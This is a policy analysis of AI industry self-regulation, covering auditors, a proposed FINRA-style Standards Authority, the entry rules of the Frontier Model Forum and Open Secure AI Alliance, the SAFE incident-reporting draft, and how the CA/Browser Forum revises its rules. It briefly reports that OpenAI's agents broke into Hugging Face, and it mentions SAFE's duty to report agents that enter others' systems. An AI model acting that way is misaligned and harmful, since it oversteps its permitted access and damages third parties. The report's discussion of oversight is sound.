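The dates make a failure easier to notice, but the required actions are modest. A company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The auditor has no deadline to finish, and none of the five deadlines is for publishing the findings. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. The last commitment is worded even more weakly. The companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task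 force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, although its signatories accept that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The task force has since used tougher language, with its leaders warning companies in October that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force plans a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology, but it did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting.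 One of its vice-chairs is FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, whose agency can already act against companies that deceive consumers.

### Outside auditors and embedded assessors

Auditors need precise requirements to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to review whether a company follows its own framework. First, the reviewer can grade each commitment as written. Outsiders will easily understand this approach, but vague commitments leave much to the reviewer's judgment. Second, the company can turn its commitments into specific controls that staff can follow and a reviewer can test. Third, the reviewer can grade how mature the company's processes are.

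The auditor's access matters just as much. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which they describe as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole company. At the fourth and highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for frontier AI. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced.

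They also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Audit findings should expire when a company changes the system, because they can become misleading within weeks. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, but these safeguards would mostly constrain the auditors.

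Two developers have let evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

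An embedded assessor can see what a visiting auditor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped because a release was late. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the company consents to it, and the assessor can report a serious problem but cannot order a fix.

Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review led by David Beim of Columbia University for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating assessors between companies would reduce the risk of similar deference, but they would lose some of their inside knowledge.

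### A Standards Authority on the FINRA model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

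Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so an expelled firm has to leave most of the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

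The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. A draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. This account comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting and lists four proposed tasks:

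- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors

The third task could be especially useful, because vague wording made the 2023 pledges hard to score. Certifying auditors would help companies that the Accord requires to hire one, although the Authority probably won't be set up in time for the December deadline. But developers would then fund the body that decides who may audit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead that a non-profit body supervise the auditors under standards that the government approves.

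The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, and members disagree about how to divide it. The group also has not decided whom the Authority would cover. The Authority's enforcement powers matter most for compliance, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set them out.

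Without a law requiring membership, like the one that supports FINRA, a developer could respond to a fine by leaving the Authority. The Authority could still publish its findings, and a customer or insurer could insist on membership. That would make it more like INPO, but without a regulator like the NRC overseeing the same companies.

### Whether the industry can police itself

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that guardrails are needed but objects to a few large companies writing them. Cohere competes with those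 developers, and its safety framework scored lowest in the study above, but his objection may still be valid.

According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt. They thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern about a risk, whether or not those institutions can solve the problem.

Supporters mostly describe the Accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", and Dario Amodei used the same words. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called it a positive step in many ways but said it leaves other questions unanswered. Voluntary measures also let companies try several approaches before a government fixes one in law.

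Trump also argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to get into. The work is difficult, but that is a better reason to use expert auditors than to let companies check themselves, and METR's staff are already working inside Anthropic.

The record of older industries supports the critics' point that an industry body needs an outside power to enforce its rules. INPO had a regulator that could close a plant, but still struggled with Peach Bottom until the regulator acted. Responsible Care let companies report on themselves, and their pollution did not fall faster than other companies'. But the browser makers disciplined certificate issuers without waiting for a government, so the outside power does not have to be a regulator.

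In AI, the courts may provide some of that power. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a firm that skips a test pays nothing if no harm follows. An insurer that expects to pay such claims could charge the firm more before anything goes wrong, as the nuclear operators' insurer does, but it would need to see the audit results to know which firms to charge more.

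## How a newcomer joins, and how entry rules shut firms out

A company that did not found a group can help set AI safety practices in three main ways. It can join an ISO or IEC committee through its national body, apply to a selective group such as the Frontier Model Forum, or sign up to an open one such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026.

Neither industry group covers the whole market. The Forum has six members, all large American companies. The Alliance had more than 120 members in August 2026, but they did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

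| | ISO/IEC committee | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Firms that their national body accepts | Companies able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Companies, researchers and government bodies |
| First step | Apply to the national committee on AI | Email the Forum | Enrol online |
| Main cost | Staff time, travel and any national fee | Fees for at least three years, perhaps $500,000 a year | No fee on its website |
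| Vote | A say in one country's vote | One seat on the board | No voting rules on its website |

### Joining an ISO or IEC committee

A firm cannot join SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI, directly. It joins the national committee that follows SC 42's work, usually in four steps:

1. Find out who runs the national committee. In the United States, ANSI leaves this to INCITS, a standards group for information technology. In the United Kingdom, BSI runs the committee itself.
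2. Apply for a seat and pay any fee. National bodies set their own terms, and some prefer nominations from trade associations to applications from single firms.
3. Attend meetings and help decide how the country will vote and comment.
4. Ask the national body to appoint one of the firm's engineers to an SC 42 working group.

The firm's vote has little weight. If 30 organisations vote on the national committee, the firm has one-thirtieth of the say over one country's vote, and SC 42 has about 48 participating countries. The engineer in the working group can have much more influence, because working groups write most of the text.

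Staff time usually costs more than the fee. Suppose an engineer costs the firm $250,000 a year and works one day a week on the committee. That time costs $50,000 a year, and two trips to plenary meetings might add $10,000. If the engineer needs 18 months to learn the process, as one participant told Roberts and Ziosi, the firm will have spent $90,000 by then. In return, the firm gets a way into the process that its rivals don't control, because the national body sets the terms of entry even if competitors sit on the national committee.

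### Applying to the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out three criteria:

- **Capability.** The applicant must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment.
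- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and other activities, and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model in wide use for at least 12 months. An applicant can therefore trail the leaders by up to a year. Suppose the best model of a year ago scored 60 on some test, the best of six months ago scored 70 and today's best scores 80. A newcomer's model that scores 65 counts as a frontier model today. In six months it won't, because the model that scored 70 will by then have been in use for a year.

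The Forum does not publish its fees. Its operating revenue was about $3 million in 2025. If all of it came from the six members in equal shares, each paid about $500,000, and a three-year commitment would cost about $1.5 million.

The membership page lists an email address for enquiries, but no decision-maker, deadline for a decision or appeal procedure. The members' board probably decides, so an applicant's competitors would judge its safety record.

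Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, ten months after its launch. The Forum required them to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safeguards into their development process. "Building toward" suggests that an applicant does not need a finished frontier model. But a start-up may struggle to show a safety record before it has released anything, even though it would learn a good deal about safety from existing members.

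The Frontier Model Forum has six members. Its membership page lists them all, but its home page lists only the four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and omits Amazon and Meta. The home page has been updated since those two joined, as it features a report that the Forum published 11 months afterward, in April 2025.

### Signing up to the Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for securing AI systems and agents, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in just over a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Several members, including Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, are not AI developers.

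On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026). The move should reassure firms that did not want to join a group run by NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites companies, researchers and government partners to join through an online form. The website has no information on fees or voting rights, so an applicant would need to ask about both.

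Other Linux Foundation groups charge members by company size. At LF AI & Data, a company new to the Linux Foundation pays $30,000 a year if it has 500 to 1,999 employees and $60,000 if it has 5,000 or more. The top tier costs $170,000. OpenSSF, which works on the security of open-source software, also has tiers and lists a voting seat on its governing board among the benefits. If the Alliance does the same, anyone will be able to join, but the companies that pay most may have most of the votes.

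A group's name doesn't reliably show how open it is. The AI Alliance, a separate group that promotes open-source AI, accepts applications from organisations by invitation only, according to its *Join our community*. It expects members to contribute staff time and other resources instead of fees. It also has an industry association, which charges large companies $50,000 a year and offers invited "anchor" members a seat on its steering committee for $75,000.

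### What SAFE would require

The Alliance's first proposed safety practice is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited anyone to comment on the draft or suggest changes, so a firm can try to influence it without joining.

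Members of SAFE would have to report any incident in which an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report some near misses and preserve the evidence, such as the agent's prompts and a record of its actions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

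| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Under the draft, a company would have to report an incident even if it believed at the time that the agent was working in a simulation.

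Most of these duties are specific enough to count as minimum safety practices, but outsiders could check only some of them. The first report is confidential, and a company could withhold the public one for security or legal reasons.

SAFE also gives companies no legal protection for what they disclose, so a company that reports to it might be giving evidence to someone who later sues. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the programme follows the model of NASA's aviation safety reporting system, but pilots have a strong incentive to use that system because the US aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback", but companies that dislike the idea are less likely to have joined the Alliance.

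The larger problem is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the Alliance, though their models caused the incidents that preceded the proposal. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to join because of concerns that people could weaponize open-weight models, which anyone can download. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

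### A small group or a wide one

Small groups agree more easily. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, a group of six will accept it unanimously about 74% of the time, and a group of 120 about 0.2% of the time. A large group therefore can't require unanimity, and in practice a few members have to do the writing. The Alliance published its SAFE draft eight days after its launch because five companies led the work, but agreeing on the final text will be harder.

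Similarity among members helps as much as size. The Forum's members all build or deploy advanced models, so they can discuss how to test one without first explaining the basics. A bank or a chip maker has less to contribute to that discussion, though it may know more about what goes wrong when a company uses an AI agent.

A group with wide membership covers more of the market and is harder to call a cartel. Customers such as Visa would lose from an agreement that raised prices or delayed products, so their presence makes such an agreement less likely. EU competition law is also more favorable to standards that anyone affected can help write. But the number of members can be a poor guide to coverage, since the Forum's six companies account for more of the danger than the Alliance's 120 when the rule is about testing the most capable models.

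A group can get some of both advantages by letting a few experienced firms write the draft and giving everyone else a fixed period to comment. It should publish its reply to each serious objection, or the comment period will be a formality. Firms can also belong to both kinds of group, as Microsoft does with the Forum and the Alliance. Amazon has contributed software to the Alliance.

### Why a fixed cost hurts small firms more

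Suppose a group of four firms requires each member to pay for a $2 million yearly audit, whatever the firm's size. The table compares this with splitting the $8 million total in proportion to revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Fixed fee as a share of revenue | Fee if split by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.004% | $7.8 million |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | $156,000 |
| $100 million | 2% | $15,600 |
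| $20 million | 10% | $3,100 |

The fixed audit fee is trivial for the largest firm but could wipe out the smallest firm's profit. If the smallest firm closed and half its customers moved to the largest, the largest would gain $10 million in revenue, five times its own audit fee. A company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

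Splitting the bill by revenue relieves small firms of most of the burden, but the largest firm then pays 98% of the total and may expect to control the audits. A compromise is to cap the fee at, say, 0.5% of revenue. The two smaller firms would pay $500,000 and $100,000, and the two larger ones would cover the missing $3.4 million between them.

Other requirements also burden small firms more than large ones, as fixed fees do. A company with a legal department and a security team on call can easily meet SAFE's four-day deadline, but a ten-person start-up might have to stop its other work to do so.

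The group should reduce what small firms pay for the test, but still require them to take the same test as larger firms. The danger depends on what a model can do, and a company with $20 million in revenue could release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

### Whom the Standards Authority would cover

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face the same questions as they plan their Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules for testing models and certify auditors. In late September 2026 they had not decided how membership would work. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, partly because the definition of a frontier model is still vague. The Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold that the Authority itself would set.

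Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry. A developer of open models might have no part in writing the standards and then have to meet them a year later, when changing its methods would be expensive. Being left out of the first round would also save these developers money, but customers might come to distrust any model the Authority had not evaluated.

Meta belongs to the Forum, and under the White House Accord it has agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. If the Authority later certifies auditors, Meta may end up choosing from a list that three of its competitors helped approve.

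The choice of leaders could ease these concerns or add to them. 李 reports that the working group has discussed outsiders such as Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Both are experts in AI safety, but Christiano would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI's rivals, and Barnes out of decisions about certifying METR.

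The founders could avoid much of the dispute by letting any developer that might reach the threshold within, say, two years help write the standards. They could also let people who do not work for any developer set the threshold.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Critics say leading companies support safety rules because the rules keep competitors out. This is most plausible when a rule matches what the leaders already do. If the three largest firms already give evaluators ten days with each new model, a ten-day rule would require only newcomers to change.

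A rule can also exclude a whole way of doing business without mentioning it. Suppose a group requires every member to be able to withdraw a dangerous model from use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but a developer that lets people download the weights cannot, because it can't recall the copies.

Defenders of the rule reply that the danger remains even if the leaders profit from it. The Paris Call acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Exempting such models from a safety practice because it is inconvenient for their developers would leave the public exposed. Rules also restrain the leaders, who might otherwise cut their own testing when a rival gets close.

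Both sides of the argument have commercial interests, so it is more useful to examine the rule itself. Anthropic sells access to closed models and worries about open ones. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both, and the Alliance it founded argues that open systems are safer because defenders can inspect and adapt them. A good rule describes the danger it is meant to reduce and allows any method that reduces it equally well. For open models, instead of requiring developers to withdraw a model, a group could require them to test it with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights. That rule might still stop some open releases, but only those that fail the test.

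### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that the AI Industry Alliance of China had organised. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of frontier AI. These commitments overlap heavily with those Western developers made in Seoul and are similarly general.

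The Seoul commitments are the clearest link between the two groups of companies, because three Chinese developers signed them alongside the Forum's members. But they created no organisation where the companies could keep working together.

ISO and IEC offer a permanent but slow meeting place. Chinese and American developers can both join SC 42's work through their national bodies.

The industry groups are a less certain route. The Forum's criteria don't mention nationality. A Chinese developer could probably pass the capability test, since The Stack describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as close to the frontier. But all six members are American, and US export controls could make it difficult to share technical details with a Chinese company. The Open Secure AI Alliance's invitation also has no national limit, and Chinese developers can comment on the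 SAFE draft.

Chinese and American developers could also adopt the same practice separately, without exchanging secrets or joining the same organisation. If each group followed the ten-day testing practice proposed earlier, readers could compare their published results.

### Six tests of fair entry

A newcomer can use the following tests before applying to a group, and founders can use them when writing its entry rules. The sample rules are suggestions.

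| Test | Sample rule | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Each criterion names the evidence that satisfies it | Yes, but they leave room for judgement | Open invitation |
| Deadline for decisions | The group decides within 60 days | None on its membership page | None on its website |
| Reasons for refusal | The group explains in writing which criterion the firm failed | No such promise on its membership page | No such promise on its website |
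| Appeal | Someone whom no member employs reviews the refusal | None on its membership page | None on its website |
| Scaled fees | No firm pays more than a set share of its revenue | No published fees | No published fees |
| Use without membership | Any firm may follow the practice and say so | Anyone can read its published reports | Anyone can read the SAFE draft |

Deadlines matter because a group can keep a rival out by never answering its application. Written reasons for a refusal let the firm correct the problem and apply again. They also discourage members from refusing a competitor for commercial reasons, because the members would have to invent a safety reason and defend it on appeal. An open group needs these rules less when admitting members, but it still needs them if it can expel members or deny them a vote.

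The last test matters most for safety, because a firm that fails the other five may still be willing to follow the practice. Such a firm should be able to hire the same auditors as members, at the same price, and appear on the same public list of firms that comply. Customers and insurers could then choose suppliers by whether they follow the practice, and being refused membership would harm a careful firm much less.

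## How a group revises its practices

Minimum safety practices for AI will go out of date quickly, so a group should agree on how to change them before any member wants a particular change. The rules it chooses affect whether the minimum tends to become stricter or weaker.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the rules for web certificates, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029. No member voted against it. Frontier AI developers have no shared procedure like this, and each amends its own safety framework. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models.

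### What should trigger a revision

A group should reopen a practice after a serious incident, when models gain a relevant new capability, when someone develops a better test, or on a fixed date.

Incidents are the easiest trigger for revision to agree on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends updating standards in response to incident trends. But a group that waits for incidents acts only after someone has suffered harm. This problem came up in the certificate debate, when a Japanese issuer asked for examples of attacks that the new limits would prevent. Clint Wilson of Apple, who had proposed the limits, replied that evidence of widespread attacks would persuade more people but would come too late (CA/Browser Forum, *2025-02-27 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group*, 2025).

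A capability trigger prompts a review earlier. For example, members could agree to review their biological weapons test within 30 days of any model outscoring human experts on it. They should also look for a new test once every member's model scores above 95% on the old one, because the scores no longer distinguish between models.

Scheduling reviews in advance helps a group catch changes that nobody has reported. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks eight times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two. A group therefore needs to review its practices for AI agents at least once a year, whereas ISO can wait five years to review a new standard.

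### Proposing a change and voting on it

The procedure in the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* is short enough for an AI group to copy:

1. A voting member publishes a proposal that two other voting members endorse.
2. Members discuss it for at least seven days. The proposer can post a new version at any time, which restarts the seven days. The proposal lapses if 90 days pass without a new version or a vote.
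3. Members have seven days to vote, by email to a public list.
4. The proposal passes if it wins two-thirds of the certificate issuers' votes and at least half plus one of the browser makers' votes. Abstentions don't count, but more than half of the active members must take part.
5. Members have 30 or 60 days to declare any patents that the change would affect.

A change can therefore take effect after about 44 days plus a little administrative time, while the default votes and comment periods for revising an ISO standard take 26 weeks.

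Certificate issuers and browser makers are counted separately, so each group has a veto. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the issuers voted 20 to 11 against, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). Entrust, which voted no, complained that nobody had provided a comprehensive security analysis. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, also cited a poll in which 81% of the DigiCert customers who responded opposed the change. Browser makers have used their veto too. Sectigo's *root causes 451 a year in cabf ballots* describes a proposal on checking website ownership that won several issuers' votes but failed because no browser maker supported it.

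After issuers vetoed the 398-day limit in 2019, Apple decided to enforce it on its own for certificates issued from September 2020, according to Helme's *certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from sep 2020*. Issuers had little choice but to comply, since few websites would accept certificates that stopped their sites from working for Apple's users.

### Cutting certificates from 398 days to 47

A certificate shows that an issuer checked on a particular day who controlled a website. The website may later change hands, or someone may steal the certificate's secret key. Issuers can cancel a certificate, but browsers do not always receive the notice in time. An early expiry date limits the damage even if cancellation fails.

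Issuers could also reuse an old check for up to 398 days. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, pointed out that an attacker who briefly took over a website could pass the check, wait 398 days before requesting a certificate, and then use it for another 398, a total of 796 days. Apple proposed limits of ten days for reusing a check and 47 days for a certificate, which would cut the total to 57.

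Wilson (2024) explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that the figure of 47 days is the sum of a 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day. A website can use a 45-day certificate and replace it after 30 days, which leaves two weeks to fix any problem.

The strongest objections came from HARICA, a Greek certificate issuer, in the email thread *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025). HARICA expected to issue eight times as many certificates, which is consistent with cutting their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47, a factor of about 8.5. It doubted that the public certificate logs could handle the volume and pointed out that many customers still replaced certificates by hand. It wanted the maximum lifetime reduced only to 100 days, and not until 2030.

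Wendy Brown, who worked on the US government's certificate programme, asked what security a 45-day certificate added over a 90-day one. Another participant answered that halving the life of a certificate halves the exposure if something goes wrong. Brown also noted that many organisations ban changes to their systems at certain times of year. Gable replied that automatic replacement was no riskier than other changes that software makes during such a ban.

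These replies support shorter certificate lifetimes but do not show that 47 days is the right limit. Gable had no strong view on whether to stop at 47 days or 100. Wilson argued that members would have to take the earlier steps to learn whether the later ones were feasible, and that they could still change the dates if serious problems appeared.

The proposal changed considerably before the vote. GlobalSign described the early draft, IdenTrust reported the 2028 date, and Random Number Digest's *February, 2025* (2025) reported the move to 2029.

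| Version | Final limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's draft, autumn 2024 | 45 days | April 2027 |
| Text at the start of 2025 | 47 days | March 2028 |
| HARICA's counter-proposal | 100 days | March 2030 |
| Adopted text | 47 days | March 2029 |

Sectigo, Google and Mozilla endorsed the final version. Voting closed on 11 April 2025, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the result:

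| | 2019 proposal | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers in favour | 11 | 25 |
| Issuers against | 20 | 0 |
| Issuers abstaining | 2 | 5 |
| Browser makers in favour | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

Four of the five issuers that abstained gave reasons, which Helme reproduces in *shorter certificates are coming*. TWCA, from Taiwan, thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. IdenTrust was not convinced that shorter lifetimes would help certificates that also verify an organisation's identity. Two Japanese issuers supported the direction but worried about the timetable or the cost to customers.

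Helme attributes the wide support to Apple's willingness to gather comments and adapt the text. Apple's action in 2020 probably also mattered, because an issuer that voted no could expect the browser makers to impose a limit anyway. HARICA voted in favour despite its objections.

*Results of Review Period* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that no member made a patent claim and that the new rules took effect on 16 May. That was 108 days after the formal discussion began.

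### Giving members time to comply

The limits tighten in three steps. Coclin (2025), in *47 Days*, lists them with the limits on reusing a check of who controls a website:

| From | Maximum life of a certificate | Maximum reuse of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Issuers got ten months' notice of the first step and almost four years' notice of the last. DigiCert adopted the 200-day limit on 24 February 2026, almost three weeks early, according to its *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*. A firm that starts early can find problems before the rule takes effect.

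If a proposal names a calendar date as its start date, a long debate can use up the time members need to prepare. When the date is 1 January and the debate runs four months over, members lose four months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion Period* (2025) explains that Gable later proposed letting the Forum set a period after adoption instead. An AI group could give members six months from adoption, and less for an urgent fix.

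### How a minority or a newcomer could have changed the text

The five issuers that abstained could not have blocked the 2025 proposal alone. If they had all voted no, it would still have won 25 of 30 issuer votes, or 83%. Blocking it would also have required six supporters to switch sides, leaving it with 19 votes. Two of the four browser makers could have blocked it by voting no, because it needed the support of three.

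A minority had a better chance of influencing the text during the discussion. HARICA could have put its 100-day schedule to a vote if two other members had endorsed it. HARICA did not do so, but it and other critics probably helped delay the last step by a year, since Apple moved the date while they were objecting to it.

Any outsider who signs the Forum's patent agreement can also join a working group and post to the public list, but only voting members can propose changes or vote. Cybertrust Japan won approval as an issuer in February 2025, subject to a six-month probation. It was still on probation in April, so it could argue its case but not vote. By July 2026 it was a voting member and supported a follow-up proposal, which passed 19–0 among issuers and 2–0 among browser makers, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026).

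The Forum adopted all three steps at once, so the strictest limit will take effect by default. Members can still vote before March 2029 to stop at 100 days, but they would need the same two majorities. HARICA would therefore have to persuade two-thirds of the issuers and most of the browser makers, while Apple does not need another vote.

### AI developers change their own frameworks

Rivals have no vote on a frontier AI developer's safety framework. The company's own leaders decide, and under the Seoul commitments they have only to explain the change publicly. Changes at three leading developers in 2025 and 2026 went in both directions:

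| Date | Framework | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 | Recommended security levels for dangerous capabilities and added an approach to models that deceive their developers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and added a clause about rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Narrowed the insider threats that one of its security standards had to cover |
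| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Added harmful manipulation and covered more internal uses of models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause and added regular public risk reports |

All three companies have made some safeguards conditional on what their rivals do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's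 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards in a similar situation, but required it to then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that one firm's safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a rival's model instead. If the first unprotected model adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and each later one adds one point, a firm that follows the first can say that it adds only one point. But three firms that each use this excuse add three points together. The excuse is also weaker if the rival's model is less capable than the firm's own or has fewer users.

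Anthropic's 2026 revision, version 3.0, went further. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Chris Painter of METR saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could grow too gradually to raise alarm.

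At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Dropping the promise therefore did not rule out a pause, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires one.

Critics have also objected to the timing and presentation of changes. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model released under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the company for weakening the standard at the last minute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that OpenAI's framework no longer required safety tests of many fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. He said OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because its usage policies and monitoring could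 deal with that risk better.

### How the floor rises or falls

In the earlier survey example, four firms gave outside evaluators 5, 10, 15 and 30 days with each new model. Suppose they have since adopted a ten-day minimum, and competition then makes three of them want to lower it to five.

| Voting rule | Votes needed to raise the floor | Votes needed to lower it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
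| Unanimity | 4 | 4 | The fourth firm keeps the floor at ten days |
| Simple majority or two-thirds | 3 | 3 | The floor falls to five days |
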